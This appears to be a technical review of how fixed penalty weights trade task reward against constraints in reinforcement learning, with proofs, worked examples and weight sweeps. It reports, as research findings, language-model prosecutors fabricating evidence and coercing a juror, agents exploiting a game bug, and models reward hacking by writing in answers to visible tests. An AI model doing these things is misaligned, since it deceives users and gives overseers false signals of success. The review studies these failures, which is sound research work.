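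They then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned strategy in a game and trained for 200 steps. The table gives results for the 4B model, then the 8B model. The last two columns give changes over the penalised training.

| Starting point | Fewer misaligned strategies before training | Fewer after training with the penalty | Greater persuasion after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
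| Guidance in the prompt | 6%, 14% | 57%, 55% | 27%, 26% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 45%, 16% | 72%, 61% | 31%, 49% |

Penalised training improved both conduct and persuasion, and it worked best when combined with guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games. Starting from the model's own clean games gave little advantage over guidance alone. The penalty limited persuasion. Without it, and with the ordinary prompt, the increase in the juror's belief grew by 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model. But the 8B model regained some of the lost persuasion when it started from better examples, so the loss occurred partly because the model failed to find permitted arguments that were persuasive.

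Coercion fell more than distortion. One possible reason is that the penalty applied only once per game to each strategy, so a prosecutor who invented six pieces of evidence received the same penalty as one who invented a single piece. Wei and colleagues did not test a penalty on the number of invented claims.

An added training exercise taught the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as models trained on the outcome alone. The penalty reduced misconduct but did not improve recognition much.

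The auditor supplied both the penalty and the final measurements, so a prosecutor could have learned to exploit its blind spots. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts in 30 games, some of them played by penalised models, which makes it less likely that exploiting blind spots explains the whole improvement. The broad pattern also held with a different juror model and in two other tasks, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

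### When the task reward improves both

Training on the task alone can also improve behaviour that it doesn't directly reward. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the outcome they cared about. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and gained more points by passing checkpoints, so both the reward and the score rose. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start and let it survive without playing.

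Debate is a closer comparison with the Old Bailey study because its reward is also another model's belief. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of a model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy in this way.

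One debater always defended the wrong answer, so the property here is whether the judge reaches the right answer rather than the honesty of both debaters. Much of the benefit came from hearing both sides, since the judge was almost as accurate after reading two one-sided cases together as after a debate. But further training improved accuracy only when the debaters could answer each other.

Cho and colleagues provide a formula that helps explain these differences. They consider training that rewards success but penalises departure from the starting model. For a given input, the best policy chooses each kind of behaviour r in proportion to

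starting share of r × exp(g(r)/β)

Here g(r) is the behaviour's success rate, and β sets how strongly training resists change. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. If s(r) is the probability that the behaviour is safe, their algebra implies

change in average safety = covariance of s and exp(g/β) ÷ average of exp(g/β)

with the covariance and average taken over the starting model's behaviour. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. Safety improves if the safer behaviours tend to succeed more, and falls if they tend to succeed less.

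Suppose a model fabricates evidence in 20% of its arguments, and honest arguments succeed half the time. The formula then gives these shares of fabricated arguments after training.

| Success rate of fabrication | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 65% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.5% |

If fabrication earns more reward than honesty, training makes it the dominant behaviour. If a judge or opponent catches it often enough, it nearly disappears. If the two earn equal reward, the reward doesn't favour either, so fabrication should stay at its original rate. That rate may still drift in practice, because a learner tries only a limited sample of behaviours and can settle on whichever successful one it finds first.

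The formula covers one input at a time, so it doesn't guarantee what happens on inputs outside training. In Cho and colleagues' tests on five sets of harmful prompts, reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 3 percentage points on average. By contrast, two models fine-tuned to imitate worked solutions gave harmful answers 25 points more often than before. Reinforcement learning also raised the rate in some cases. On the largest set of prompts, one 32B model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after it trained on mathematics.

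### More training and more capable models

If violations raise the task reward, more optimisation should produce more of them, as the first row of the example shows. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and Riverraid. With five of the rewards, larger networks did worse on the outcome the researchers wanted, and in four of those cases the decline was sudden. Even so, the flawed reward and the desired outcome were usually positively correlated. A good correlation across ordinary behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring behaviour is acceptable.

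Longer training can have a similar effect. In a version of Riverraid that penalised jerky movement too lightly, training first improved the intended outcome and later harmed it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a higher reward tends to mean better answers, but this stops being true as the model moves towards unusual outputs that exploit flaws in the reward. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

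Recent experiments on language models also suggest that reinforcement learning itself increases reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model that had received additional reinforcement learning, on identical tasks with tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked rewards substantially more often. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles in which a program could cheat the checker. On separate coding problems, Qwen3-8B's hacking rate rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% afterwards. The model cheated differently on these problems, for example by writing in the answers to the visible tests, so it had learned more than one specific trick.

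The effect of model size is less consistent. *Countdown-Code* found larger and coding-specialised models more vulnerable, while *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, though a 32B model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of its two rewards. Under the poorer one, the signal pointed the wrong way on average at every model size. Wei and colleagues saw the same rise in misconduct in a 14B prosecutor as in their smaller ones.

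A larger model can also produce better work while exploiting the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with a weak model as grader. All three got similar scores from the weak grader, but the larger models got higher scores from a panel of stronger judges. At every size, the weak grader's score peaked late in training, after the panel's score had peaked. The version the weak grader scored highest was 0.45% to 1.81% below the panel's peak score.

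## Which behaviour does a fixed weight make best?

Suppose training always finds the policy with the highest expected weighted sum of the two rewards. Real training falls short of this, but the assumption lets us separate the effect of the weight from the effect of an imperfect learner.

Let R be a policy's expected task return and P its expected property return. With penalty weight w, the best policy maximises R + w × P, so one unit of property return counts as much as w units of task return. Of two policies, the one with the higher P scores higher if it loses less than w units of task return for each extra unit of P.

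### Comparing the best policies at two weights

Let policy 1 be best at weight w₁ and policy 2 be best at a higher weight w₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

R₁ + w₁P₁ ≥ R₂ + w₁P₂

R₂ + w₂P₂ ≥ R₁ + w₂P₁

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves

(w₂ − w₁) × (P₂ − P₁) ≥ 0

Since w₂ is larger than w₁, P₂ is at least P₁. The first line also gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ w₁ × (P₂ − P₁). The right-hand side can't be negative, so R₁ is at least R₂. Raising the weight therefore never lowers the property return and never raises the task return. The same is true of raising the mixing weight λ, since λ rises with w. The proof assumes nothing about the environment or the number of policies.

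When P₂ is larger than P₁, the same two lines also give the price of the change:

w₁ ≤ (R₁ − R₂) / (P₂ − P₁) ≤ w₂

If Yang and colleagues' controllers had been exactly optimal, moving from λ = 0.25 to λ = 0.5 would have lowered raw reward by between 1/3 and 1 unit for each unit of verifier reward gained. The proof doesn't cover the delay and utilisation they measured, because neither is a term in the sum.

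Imperfect training weakens the guarantee by an amount that is easy to calculate. If each policy scores within δ of the best possible score at its weight, adding the two inequalities gives

P₂ ≥ P₁ − 2δ / (w₂ − w₁)

With δ = 0.05, raising the weight from 1/3 to 1 could lower the property return by as much as 0.15. The closer the two weights are, the larger this drop can be, so a fine sweep of weights can easily give results that are out of order.

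### Three policies and a jump

The guarantee gives the direction of change but not its size. Consider three made-up policies.

| Policy | Task score | Property score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.8λ |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.1λ |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5λ |

A is best when λ is below 5/13 (about 0.385), and C is best when λ is above it. The two score equally at 5/13, where 1 − 0.8λ = 0.5 + 0.5λ. B scores higher than A only if λ is above 3/7 (about 0.429), and higher than C only if λ is below 1/3. No λ meets both conditions, so B is never best. As λ passes 5/13, the best policy's property score jumps from 0.2 to 1.0 and its task score halves.

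Going from A to B lowers the task score by 0.3 and raises the property score by 0.4, so it is worthwhile only if the weight on the property score is above 0.75. Going from B to C lowers the task score by 0.2 for the same gain, so it needs a weight above 0.5. Any weight high enough to justify the first step also justifies the second, so B is never the best of the three.

Suppose the designer needs a property score of at least 0.6. B is the best policy that qualifies, but every weight leads to either A or C. A falls short of the requirement, and C exceeds it but scores 0.2 lower than B on the task. A designer who tries λ = 0.35 and then λ = 0.4 will see far too little of the property, then a large drop in task performance, and no value in between will produce B.

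If B's task score were slightly higher, at 0.8 instead of 0.7, the rates for the two steps would swap. The first step would lose 0.5 of task score per unit of constraint score gained, and the second would lose 0.75. B would then be best for every w between 0.5 and 0.75 (λ between 1/3 and 3/7), whereas with a task score of 0.7 it isn't best at any weight.

### Straight lines and the trade-off curve

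A graph with the property score on the horizontal axis and the task score on the vertical axis shows the same result. All outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with slope −w, and lines further from the origin have higher scores. The best policy is at the last attainable point the line touches as it moves outwards. A heavier weight makes the line steeper, which moves the point of contact from A towards C.

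At a property score of 0.6, the straight line from A to C has a task score of 0.75. B's task score is 0.7, so B lies below that line, in a dent in the trade-off curve. An outward-moving line of any slope therefore touches A or C after it touches B. If B's task score were 0.8, B would lie above the line from A to C, and lines of some slopes would touch B last.

*Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives the general version of this picture, a curve showing the best attainable value of the objective at each limit. If the curve has no dents, a straight line can touch it at any chosen limit without crossing it anywhere. The slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier, which is also the rate at which the best value changes as the limit moves.

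Any policy that a fixed weight makes best is also the best policy for some required property score. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called this feature "fail-safe". If another policy had at least as much of the property and a higher task return, its weighted sum would be higher too, so the first policy couldn't have been best. In the original example, A is the right answer for any required score up to 0.2, and C is right for any above 0.6 and up to 1.0. Between those ranges the right answer is B, which no weight produces.

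*A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965), a reply to Everett, objected that this helps little in such cases. Every weight has a solution, but there is no apparent way to combine those solutions (here A and C) into a reasonable approximation of the one wanted (B).

### A smooth curve with an unreachable middle

The jump doesn't depend on having only three policies. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a continuous range of choices, adapted from earlier work by Degrave and Korshunova. The problem is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to

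minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε

where ε is between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1. The best choice is therefore the largest x that the limit allows, where sin x = ε. For ε = 0.6, x is about 0.64 and cos x is 0.8.

With a fixed penalty, the problem is to minimise cos x + w sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − w sin x, is negative inside the interval, so the graph is an arch and its lowest point is at one end. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. If w is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the limit has had no effect. If w is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x = 0 and the objective is at its worst. If w = 1, both ends are minima. No weight gives the constrained answer for any ε.

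Setting the slope of the sum to zero at the constrained answer gives a Lagrange multiplier of w = ε/√(1−ε²), which is 0.75 for ε = 0.6. With this weight, the sum is 1.25 at the constrained answer, 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2. The sum is highest at the constrained answer, so the supposedly correct weight makes that answer the worst choice in the interval.

A fixed weight can find the best choice for a different pair of functions. Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 1)² subject to x² ≤ 0.25, with x between 0 and 1. The best choice is x = 0.5. The penalised sum (x − 1)² + w × x² has its minimum at x = 1/(1 + w), so w = 1 gives exactly 0.5, and other weights give every other x above 0. Both functions are convex, meaning they curve upwards like a bowl. Ramirez and colleagues prove that when the objective and the constraint are both convex and the constrained problem has a Lagrange multiplier,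 using that multiplier as the fixed weight makes the constrained answer a minimum of the sum. Neural networks rarely satisfy this condition. Checking the trade-off curve for a dent near the limit doesn't save work either, because finding the curve there means solving the constrained problem.

### Randomised policies fill in the dents

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the cosine problem, a policy can randomise, which fills in the dents in the trade-off curve. If a learner tosses a fair coin before each episode and follows A on heads and C on tails, its average task score is 0.75 and its average property score is 0.6. This beats the original B, which has the same property score but a task score of 0.7. B is therefore no longer an efficient choice when mixtures are allowed, and a weighted sum should not select it.

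*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. If policies can choose actions at random, the attainable combinations of expected returns form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. With two rewards it is a polygon. A policy is then efficient exactly when it is best for some set of positive weights. If policies have to be deterministic, a policy that is best for some set of positive weights is still efficient, but an efficient policy may not be best for any positive weights. For example, the original B is efficient among the three deterministic policies, because neither A nor C beats it on both scores, but no weight makes it best.

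The requirement that both weights be positive matters at λ = 0. With the task reward alone, the delivery robot in the earlier example has no reason to avoid the flower bed, because both its routes are equally fast. Any λ above 0 makes the route around the flower bed strictly better. For exact optima, a tiny weight is therefore enough to remove every violation that gains nothing on the task, and a larger weight is needed only for violations that increase the task reward.

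### The right weight may not pick the right policy

Filling in the dents creates a new difficulty, because no fixed weight makes a mixture of A and C the only best policy. As λ rises, the sliding line touches the polygon at one corner for a range of weights, then along a whole edge at a single weight, then at the next corner. At λ = 5/13, A, C and every mixture of them tie for the best weighted score, 9/13. The half-and-half mixture is therefore one of the best policies, but so is A, which has a third of the required property score. Just below 5/13 only A is best, and just above it only C is.

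Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions, one with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 and the other with 0.8 and 0.2. A weighted sum favours one action or the other, except at equal weights, where all mixtures tie. They recommend a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies each return's shortfall from its own maximum by a weight and minimises the larger result. With equal weights, the rule picks the half-and-half mixture, because any other mixture makes one shortfall larger. If the first weight is twice the second, it picks the mixture with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, where the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4. A designer can therefore get any mixture by choosing the weights that correspond to it. However, the algorithm is more complicated and keeps changing the weights on the rewards during training.

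Randomising may also be undesirable in itself. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) describes a spaceship that carries a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow route that always succeeds, a faster one that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and works 85% of the time. The aim is to minimise average time while completing at least 88% of missions. The table shows the best deterministic policy for this aim and the two main alternatives.

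| Route out, route back | Missions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Teleporter, slow | 85% | 8.5 |
| Fast, slow | 90% | 14.5 |
| Slow, slow | 100% | 22 |

No weight makes the desired policy, in the middle row, score highest. It beats the policy in the first row only if a completed mission is worth at least 120 units of time, and the one in the last row only if a completed mission is worth at most 75.

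A mixture that uses the first row 65% of the time and the last row 35% of the time completes 90.25% of missions in an average of 13.2 units, which beats the middle row on both measures. But its successful missions take either 10 units or 22, while the middle policy's always take 16. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a user may prefer the more consistent policy, a preference that the two averages don't reflect.

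### The monitoring problem

In the spaceship example, a designer who dislikes randomness can fall back on a deterministic policy that meets the requirement. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a problem in which any policy that depends only on the current state has to randomise. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base.

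The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability everywhere. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, which meets both requirements exactly and leaves as much time as possible for the base.

The weighted-sum version gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, w₁ for each step in region 1 and w₂ for each step in region 2. The table shows the best behaviour when w₁ > w₂ and when both weights are 1. Swapping the regions gives the cases where w₂ > w₁.

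| Weights | Best behaviour | Time at base, in region 1, in region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w₂ < w₁ < 1 | Alternate between base and region 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| w₁ > 1 and w₁ > w₂ | Stay in region 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| w₁ = w₂ = 1 | Every policy ties | Any attainable split |

Equal weights below 1 don't help, because the agent still spends half its time at the base and one of the regions therefore gets at most a quarter. With equal weights above 1, the agent settles in one region and neglects the other. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, it receives 1 at every step whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, including the wanted one, so the reward can't guide a learner to it.

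Many learners also receive a small bonus for acting randomly, which would break this tie in favour of equal probabilities, and these happen to be the right answer here. But if the requirements were 40% and 20%, the agent would still spend a third of its time in each place and miss the first requirement.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. An ordinary problem without constraints always has a best policy that is deterministic, while a constrained problem often has only randomised solutions. They also prove that, at the right weights, every solution of the constrained problem maximises the weighted sum. If all those solutions are randomised, at least one deterministic policy that doesn't solve the constrained problem must tie with them.

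An agent can use memory instead of randomness. If it repeats the sequence base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2, it also spends a third of its time in each place. It needs to remember where it has been because its choice at the base alternates. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy also uses memory. The weights keep changing while the agent operates, and each one records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement.

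### Goals that no single reward can express

A reward that isn't a weighted sum may not avoid these problems either. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to identify exactly what must be true of a goal for this to hold.

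A cost limit breaks one such condition. In the earlier example, the fast route has a cost of 10, the slow route has a cost of 0 and the limit is 5. The fast route exceeds the limit, so it ranks below the slow one. Taking each route half the time meets the limit and is faster on average than always taking the slow route, so it ranks above both. But under any single reward, the expected return of this mixture is the average of the two routes' returns. An average can't be higher than both, so no single reward can rank the three options correctly.

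In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general theorem about goals that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. If a single reward can reproduce such a ranking, then a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards can too.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is linear in its expected discounted visits, since it is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times those visits. If the new reward ranks policies only by R and P, then two policies with equal R and equal P must have equal returns under the new reward. Because all three quantities are linear in the visits, the new return must be a weighted sum of R and P, plus a constant.

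Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four kinds of goal:

- maximise one return once another has reached a threshold
- maximise the lowest of several returns
- give one return absolute priority and use the next only to break ties
- meet as many thresholds as possible

None of them is expressible as a single reward, except in special cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

The multilingual training method *R3S* uses a single-number reward that no weighted sum of correctness and language can match, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. The reward depends on whether each response is both correct and in the right language, which can't be determined from the two averages. Suppose two models each answer correctly half the time and use the right language half the time. If the first model's correct answers are exactly the ones in the right language, it earns an average of 0.5, assuming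 its responses pass the other checks. If the second model's correct answers are all in the wrong language, it earns 0.05. Any weighted sum of the two averages gives both models the same score. Scoring combinations of events within an episode can therefore help when the goal concerns those combinations, but a limit on an average over many episodes is not such a goal.

The theorem also depends on a strict definition of success, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. Skalse and Abate defend this by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. If the wanted policy only has to be best, a reward of 0 for the action it would take and −1 for any other is enough for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. This would work for B, but writing the reward requires knowing what B does in every state,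 which is what training was supposed to discover. It doesn't work for the monitoring problem, because no reward of this kind can make a randomised policy the only best one. Whenever a policy that mixes two actions is best, always taking either of them is just as good.

Giving the learner the threshold directly, without converting it into a reward, can also go wrong. Vamplew and colleagues describe what happens when the spaceship's learner applies the 88% rule to each decision in turn. On the return leg, the fast route succeeds 90% of the time, so the learner chooses it because it meets the threshold and takes less time than the slow route. Given that choice, only the slow route out keeps the success rate for the whole mission above 88%. The learner therefore goes slow out and fast back, which completes 90% of missions in an average of 19.9 units of time, although going fast out and slow back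 would complete the same share in 14.5.

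## How do performance and violations change as the weight rises?

If training always found the best policy, a heavier weight could never increase violations or raise task return. That result doesn't give the size of the changes, and in practice training often doesn't find the best policy, so researchers measure the effects with a weight sweep. They train a separate policy at each of several fixed weights, keep everything else the same, and record each policy's task return and violations.

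### Eight tasks and 25 weights

Spoor and colleagues ran an unusually thorough sweep on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In the four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a small robot moves around a flat area and must avoid certain zones or objects. In the four velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a jointed body runs forward as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit.

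The 25 penalty weights ran from w = 0.1 to w = 10 (λ from about 0.09 to 0.91), each about 21% larger than the one before. For each weight and task, Spoor and colleagues trained ten policies that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the random choices made in training. This took 2,000 runs of 35 million steps each. The results in the March 2026 version of the study are averages over the last 5% of training. The researchers also rescaled the two training signals so that they balance at w = 1, which a later section discusses.

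They plotted return against cost, with one point for each weight. The slope of the resulting curve is the return gained for each extra unit of cost. Three tasks illustrate the different shapes they found:

- In Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat. Reducing cost from 150 to 50 loses little return, but reducing it from 20 to 10 loses a lot.
- In Button, the curve is nearly straight, so each unit of cost avoided loses about the same return at every weight.
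- In Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300.

Exact optimisation could not produce Hopper's curve, because randomising between a policy at the low-cost end of the flat stretch and one well beyond its high-cost end would give better average outcomes than the learner achieved along that stretch. Averaging over seeds may also distort the curve. If some seeds end with low cost and others with high cost, their average falls in between, at a point that no single policy reached.

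The curve also depends on the learning algorithm. The main experiments used PPO. When Spoor and colleagues repeated the Circle sweep with SAC, using 15 weights and five seeds, they got a worse trade-off. A sweep therefore shows the trade-off that one algorithm achieves, which may be worse than the best the task allows.

### Choosing a weight for a cost limit

Spoor and colleagues used the smoothed results to pick a weight for each of two cost limits per task, then trained ten policies at each chosen weight. The limits were 25 and 10 for navigation, and 400 and 25 for velocity. In the table, each arrow goes from the looser limit to the tighter one.

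| Task | Chosen weight w | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 → 1.07 | 45.2 → 43.4 | 4.8 → 3.9 |
| Goal | 2.31 → 4.67 | 23.8 → 5.8 | 25.5 → 8.5 |
| Button | 4.33 → 7.95 | 3.8 → 0.3 | 14.1 → 11.4 |
| Push | 0.73 → 2.24 | 5.0 → 0.9 | 28.1 → 11.9 |
| Hopper | 0.07 → 1.11 | 1,980 → 1,292 | 429 → 6 |
| Walker2d | 0.53 → 1.19 | 4,334 → 2,669 | 410 → 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.79 → 1.70 | 4,089 → 2,862 | 284 → 5 |
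| Ant | 0.61 → 1.28 | 4,023 → −2,602 | 506 → 0.5 |

For the same cost limit of 25, the chosen weight ranges from 0.73 in Push to 4.33 in Button, so a weight that suits one task can be far too high or too low for another. The effect of the tighter limit on return also varies by task, with a reduction of 76% in Goal but only 4% in Circle.

Even a weight chosen from 250 training runs often missed its target. Average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases. In the velocity tasks, the weights chosen for a limit of 25 produced costs of 6 or less, so the policies were slower and safer than the limit required. Spoor and colleagues attribute small differences between these results and their curves to smoothing.

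### Differences between seeds

Individual runs differ widely from these averages. For HalfCheetah at w = 0.79, the average cost of 284 is below the limit of 400, but the standard deviation across the ten runs is 428. Costs can't be negative, so a spread this wide means that at least one run had a cost above 800, twice the limit. For Ant at w = 1.28, the average return is −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697.

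Spoor and colleagues point out that individual runs may still break the limit even when a weight meets it on average. They ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. That would make a violation less likely in any one run, but it would also reduce return somewhat in the runs that would have complied anyway.

As the weight rose, return and cost both fell throughout in six of the eight tasks. In the other two, Push and Hopper, return rose slightly over a small range of weights, which could not happen if the optimisation were exact. Spoor and colleagues suspect that this rise comes from smoothing results that vary widely between seeds.

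A small training error could also account for the rise. Suppose each policy's weighted score is within δ of the best possible score at its own weight. The same two inequalities as in the previous section, multiplied by w₂ and w₁ before adding, give

R₂ − R₁ ≤ δ × (w₁ + w₂) / (w₂ − w₁)

where R₁ and R₂ are the returns at the lower weight w₁ and the higher weight w₂. When w₂ is 21% larger than w₁, the fraction is about 10.5. A shortfall of 1 in the weighted score could therefore let return rise by as much as 10.5 from one weight to the next. Between Canopy's two lowest weights, 1/3 and 1, the fraction is only 2. Closely spaced weights show the shape of a curve in more detail, but they need more seeds to get the order of neighbouring points right.

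### Four simulated bodies

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off in 2020 with a smaller sweep. They trained a cart with a pole (three constraints), a two-legged walker (four), a four-legged robot (four) and a humanoid (five) on a weighted sum of the task reward and the number of constraints satisfied. The constraints included limits on joint angles, joint speeds and the force on the feet. The researchers tried λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with two learning algorithms and five seeds, training for 30,000 episodes each time. They kept the strictness of the constraints at a middle setting.

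As λ rose from zero, the policies soon began to take the constraints into account, but task performance fell quickly when λ was too high.

The scale of the rewards helps explain why the useful range was narrow. The task reward is at most 1 per step, while the humanoid can earn up to 5 per step for its constraints. At λ = 0.2, it can receive at most 0.8 for walking and 1.0 for satisfying constraints. The cart, with three constraints, can receive up to 0.8 for the task and 0.6 for the constraints at the same λ. Adding a constraint therefore increases the maximum constraint reward relative to the task reward, even if λ stays the same. These maximums overstate the incentive to change behaviour, because a policy that ignores the constraints still satisfies some of them much of the time.

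At λ = 1 the learner receives no task reward. *RLVP* (2026), which combines a reward for the outcome with penalties for breaking rules along the way, tests this extreme. Training on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero on every seed.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues counted violations of each constraint separately as well as in total. The total alone can hide changes in which constraints are violated, because fewer violations of one can offset more violations of another. For example, a humanoid that stops exceeding its joint-speed limit but starts landing too hard on its feet may satisfy just as many constraints as before.

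### Sweeps with language models

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar sweep on language models that received a separate reward for saying they didn't know. Raising this reward from negative to positive made the models abstain more often and lowered their accuracy.

Some of that loss comes from how the study defines accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly. It then learns to abstain on 30 questions, of which it would have got 10 right. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, but the share of its answers that are correct, which the study also reports as adjusted accuracy, rises from 60% to 71%. Whether the heavier reward made the model worse depends on how much a user minds an unanswered question compared with a wrong answer.

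*CalibraRL* (2026) varies the weight on a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model states its confidence c, between 0 and 1, and receives

2y − 1 − w × (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With w = 1, a wrong answer given with full confidence scores −2, and one given with no confidence scores −1. No weight in the sweep was best on every dataset and every measure. A weight tuned on one set of questions may therefore be a poor choice for another, even with the same model and the same penalty.

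### Several requirements at once

All these sweeps varied a single weight. Roy and colleagues gave each requirement its own weight in their navigation task. They began with the requirement to look at the marker, then added the requirement to stay out of lava, and finally the requirement to have energy left 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights per requirement, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

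| Requirements | Combinations trained | Policies that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal. All seven weights produced a policy that met the marker requirement, and weights from 0.1 to 2 also gave good task performance. Lava is often in the way, so avoiding it changes the route. When both requirements applied, most policies either broke one of them or navigated poorly. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2, and 0.25 with 1.

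A designer can't easily solve this by tuning one weight at a time. Raising the penalty for lava reduces the relative importance of both the goal and the marker, so a marker weight that worked alone may stop working. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Roy and colleagues later trained agents with five requirements, and trying seven weights for each would take 16,807 runs.

The requirements are compatible, despite the zero in the last row. Roy and colleagues used a method that adjusts the weights during training, and their agent met all five requirements and reached its goal. A suitable set of fixed weights might exist between the values they tried, or the learner might need different weights at different stages of training.

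Roy and colleagues trained only one agent for each combination, so luck may have affected the counts. Spoor and colleagues found enough spread between seeds that a second search might find one successful combination or five. If three of the 343 combinations each worked in 30% of runs, a single search would miss all three about a third of the time. Still, the share of successes fell so sharply that chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

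### When the weight makes no difference

Sometimes a sweep produces no trade-off. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, trained simulated tutoring systems that choose what a student studies next. The task reward measures the student's engagement, but a good tutor should also increase mastery of the material. In a course with 25 concepts, they tried weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 5 on the additional term for learning.

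Every weight gave the same result. The average return was 34.79, and a severity score, which combines engagement with the size of the violations, was 70.52. Both numbers, and their standard deviations across ten seeds, were identical to those of a tutor trained on engagement alone. Better behaviour was possible in this environment, because the researchers' own method, which prevents the tutor from presenting a concept before the student has mastered its prerequisites, lowered the severity score to 39.16.

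Olukola and Rahimi explain that mastery grows very slowly in a course with long chains of prerequisites. The learning term is the weight times the gain in mastery at each step. If the gain is almost zero, so is five times the gain, and the term has little effect on the learner's behavior.

This explanation fits a bonus for mastery, but elsewhere the paper describes the same comparison as a penalty on two costs, lack of progress and engagement without learning. In a 15-concept course, the penalised tutor again matched the unpenalised one exactly, with a return of 34.64, although its reported costs imply a penalty of about 27.6. The tutor trained with the paper's own method had a return 1.9 lower, but its penalty would have been about 4.0 smaller. It would have scored higher on the penalised reward, so a learner that maximised that reward should have moved towards it.

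The exact match is also suspicious because even a tiny change in reward normally alters a neural network's training enough to change the second decimal place after a million steps. A programming error that kept the penalty from reaching the learner would explain the results better than a weak signal does, although Olukola and Rahimi report that diagnostic checks found the penalty active. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence for their conclusion that added penalties may be ineffective in courses of realistic size.

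A flat response can also mean that the smallest weight was already enough. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) varies the weight on a lava penalty from 0 to 1. When the researchers added the penalty directly to the reward, the lowest non-zero weight, 0.01, brought time in lava close to its minimum, so heavier weights could reduce it little further. Similarly, every weight that Roy and colleagues tried satisfied their marker requirement.

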